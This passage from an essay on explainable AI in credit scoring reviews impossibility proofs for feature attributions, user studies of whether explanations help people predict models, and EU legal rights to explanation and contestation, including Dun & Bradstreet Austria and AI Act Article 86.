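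Training also doesn't choose models at random from everything a tree or neural network could represent. Selbæk and Hammer predicted new people's scores from SHAP explanations better than they could have if trained models usually behaved like those in the proofs. The theorems show that this success depends on the model being reasonably regular, and a reader can't confirm that from the explanations. This matters most in a dispute, where the applicant has to rely on an explanation chosen by the lender.

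*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated, as they often are in practice. The order of importance of two such features may be reversed between equally accurate models, so a ranking that stays the same for all the models must be wrong about some of them or leave the two features unranked.

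Extra information about the model can make an explanation more useful. Suppose a lender approves scores of 0.5 or more, and tells an applicant that they would score 0.6 with an income of £45,000. The applicant then knows the decision for only that income. If the lender also guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.02 per £1,000, the applicant knows that any income from £40,000 to £50,000 would be enough, provided nothing else changes. If the explanation were a gradient instead, the lender would need to guarantee a limit on how quickly the slope can change, at least near the applicant.

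Some guarantees are too weak to help much. A tree with 20 levels can have about a million leaves, and the proof that SHAP is informative for such trees uses a sample of roughly that size. The definition of "informative" also includes an explanation even if it rules out only one combination of outputs, so it doesn't measure whether the reader learned anything useful.

An outside auditor can't establish such a guarantee by querying the model, because the score could have a narrow spike between any two inputs the auditor tried. The lender would have to build the limit into the model or prove it from the model's internals, and let someone with access check the proof.

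## Whether people understand the model better with an explanation

An explanation can be faithful and stable and still leave an applicant unable to predict the model's next decision. Researchers have to test people to find out whether an explanation helps them make such predictions.

One test of understanding is whether people can predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input.

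Suppose we ask readers a counterfactual question, whether the bank would approve the same applicant with high debt. A reader who sees that low debt contributed 0.1875 to the applicant's score of 0.9 would probably say yes, which is wrong. A reader told "with high debt, you would have been refused" would answer correctly, but only because the explanation contained the answer. A fair test needs questions that the explanation doesn't answer outright.

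In other tests, people have to choose the better of two models, notice that a model is faulty, or make their own decision with the model's help. People can do well on the last kind of test without understanding the model. If a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor working alone is right 70% of the time, the doctor can reach 90% by accepting every answer the model gives.

### Studies from 2016 to 2020

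The 2016 LIME paper by Ribeiro and colleagues included two of these tests. In one, people who were not machine-learning experts compared two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity and atheism. The first relied on accidental clues such as the word "Posting". The researchers had removed many of those clues from the second classifier's training data. The first did better on the original test data but worse on texts from elsewhere. With LIME's explanations of how the classifiers sorted a few well-chosen texts, people picked the second classifier 89% of the time.

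For the other test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. This fault was easy to recognise once it was highlighted. The same students answered both times, so some may have changed their minds just because they looked again.

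Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation on text and tabular data and collected more than 2,000 responses. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a model's output on tabular data, and a method that compared inputs with typical examples helped people predict the output after an input was changed. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which explanations helped them.

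Even data scientists can misunderstand explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools, including SHAP, on data with deliberately planted common faults, and surveyed 197 data scientists. Many took the tools' charts at face value, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

### Rules compared with weights

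In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six features. Participants learned from a small decision tree, a list of weights or a mixture of the two. These explanations were global surrogates that agreed with the network on 90% of the cases used. Participants could see the explanation in some trials and had to remember it in others.

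For mushrooms, people who could see the tree predicted 78.7% of the network's answers, compared with 65.6% for people who could see the weights. For wine, people who worked from memory did better with the weights, at 72.3% compared with 63.9% with the tree. Hiding the tree lowered accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points, while hiding the weights made no significant difference. Bin Rawshan and colleagues think the tree suited mushrooms because the relationships in the mushroom data are less linear and the tree was slightly smaller.

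People found it much harder to change a prediction than to make one. When they had to alter one feature so that the network would classify a wine differently, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with rules. The formats did not differ significantly for mushrooms. Earlier comparisons also conflict, since anchors did better in one study and LIME did better in another, so there is little basis for calling either format easier to understand in general.

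Every group in the study saw an explanation, so the study compares formats but doesn't show how much either one helps. The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check, so the remaining participants were probably better at reading explanations than the average loan applicant. The researchers did not test counterfactual explanations, or whether people follow an explanation better when they see it one step at a time.

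### How accurate an explanation has to be

Researchers usually assume that people understand a model better when its explanation is more faithful. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes. Each line had one important stretch, a peak in one class and a valley in the other. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a coloured overlay to find the important stretch.

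The researchers shifted the overlay by different amounts so that it covered all or only part of the important stretch. Each person practised on 20 lines with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get about 50% right.

| Overlap with the important stretch | Participants | Correct predictions | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
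| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Lowering faithfulness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, because most people were already close to guessing at 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with plausible effects ranging from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better. Improving a method's faithfulness score might therefore help nobody if the explanations remain too inaccurate to use.

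Even perfect overlays helped only some participants, who predicted most of the AI's answers correctly while others stayed near chance. Some people who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using, so people can predict a model's answers without being able to explain them.

The percentages in the table measure overlap, so an analyst can't read them as thresholds for a surrogate's R². Within each group, all the overlays were wrong by the same amount. A real method may be right about one applicant and badly wrong about the next, which could be harder for readers to cope with.

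### Understanding, trust and better decisions

Participants in the same study also rated the explanations, and their ratings matched their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. When the explanations were less accurate, participants' feeling that they understood did not indicate whether they had understood.

Yet many studies rely on such ratings. Of the 90 studies in the meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), 60 measured trust mainly with surveys and questionnaires. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased people's perceived understanding of an AI's decisions and their perceived trust in it. People whose perceived understanding rose more also tended to report a larger rise in trust. Neither measure shows that people could predict what the AI would do, and a fluent but false explanation might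 have had the same effect.

More trust in a model is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy. According to Baer and colleagues, several studies found that explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, while others found that explanations reduced overreliance. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which trust did not lead to more accurate final decisions. In a follow-up, explanations of single predictions had no significant effect compared with the baseline.

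Baer and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect explanations made people less accurate at identifying birds with an AI's help, especially if they were non-experts. In another, on architectural styles, incorrect explanations also left people worse at the task when they later worked alone. These results show that incorrect explanations can make decisions worse, but the participants may have changed how much they relied on the AI without understanding it any differently.

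### What EU law requires

In the Austrian case, the operator refused the customer a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information suggesting her credit standing was very good, and told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". This information did not match the assessment that had led to the refusal.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to automated decisions "a genuine right to an explanation". A company must explain the procedure it actually applied in a way that shows the person which of their data it used. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Austrian court hearing the case could, however, accept an account of how far different data would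 have changed the result.

A lender can produce such an account by querying its model, so counterfactuals may satisfy the ruling. But they would have to come from the system that made the decision. LORE's counterfactual rules, which failed about four times in ten when researchers tried them on the black box, would poorly describe the procedure "actually applied".

If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria cannot keep a general rule that denies access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. An authority with access to a black box's scoring procedure could check an explanation in ways that the customer cannot.

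The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found no general duty to explain in an early draft. Article 86 of the version adopted in 2024 lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the role that certain high-risk systems played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. These systems include credit scoring. Unlike the GDPR right in the Austrian case, Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't fully automated, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

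The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems. Article 86 would probably have little effect until those rules apply, because it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk.

### Explanations in a dispute

A developer looking for bugs wants the most revealing explanation available, while a lender facing a complaint may prefer one that is hard to challenge. Bordt and colleagues argue that this conflict of interest makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable for disputes. The lender can choose among methods that disagree, and it also chooses the settings, the comparison group and the model. In a standard German credit dataset with 20 features, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person, so an applicant who receives one can't tell why the lender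 picked it.

Bordt and colleagues add that an examiner with enough access to check the explanation would usually do better to test the decisions directly. They conclude that if society is unwilling to give lenders this much discretion, it has to forbid black-box models and require readable or otherwise constrained ones. Günther and colleagues likewise think that uninformative explanations matter more in legal settings than in debugging.

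Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that even honest explanations can reveal an error among the applicant's case and similar ones without showing that the applicant's own decision was wrong. Suppose a lender refuses someone who earns £29,900, and a counterfactual shows that it would have approved them at £30,000. If two people this similar ought to receive the same decision, the model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be the approval. Freiesleben, Meding and König reach similar conclusions for anchors and LIME.

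They propose three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing a decision. An applicant could show that the lender used incorrect data and that correcting it would change the result. The applicant could also present relevant facts that the model never considered, much as a student accused of cheating might produce earlier drafts of an essay. The third kind is disagreement among models that the lender had equally good reason to use.

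Suppose the lender trains 100 such models, and 30 would approve the applicant while 70 would refuse. Whichever decision is correct, at least 30 of the models are wrong, so a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant. This disagreement is a good reason to review the application, but it doesn't mean that the refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the applicant would default, all 70 refusals are correct.

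Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already entitles people to all this evidence. The Court's judgment partly supports this reading because it confirms people's right to check their personal data. However, it does not require lenders to train alternative models or let applicants query the model the lender used.

The case for using explanations is stronger if the applicant only needs to get a review. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, and ask only for the first. If a job applicant would have got an interview had they been white, with everything else the same, that is reason enough to investigate, even if a smaller change would also have got them one. Freiesleben and colleagues leave discrimination aside, so their proofs don't count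 against this use.

The applicant still has to receive the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to query the model themselves, much as Freiesleben and colleagues recommend for testing corrected data, so that the lender doesn't choose every example. They would limit the number of queries, because unlimited access could expose private data or let someone copy the model.

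People can easily waste a limited number of queries. A model might accept a white man but reject a black woman with the same qualifications, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different. Testing every combination of two features that the model should not use therefore takes three queries, one for each feature and one for both together. Ten yes/no features would take 1,023. Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who know the law, the model and earlier complaints, and can help people decide what to ask. They accept that this would make counterfactuals much more expensive than their supporters had hoped.
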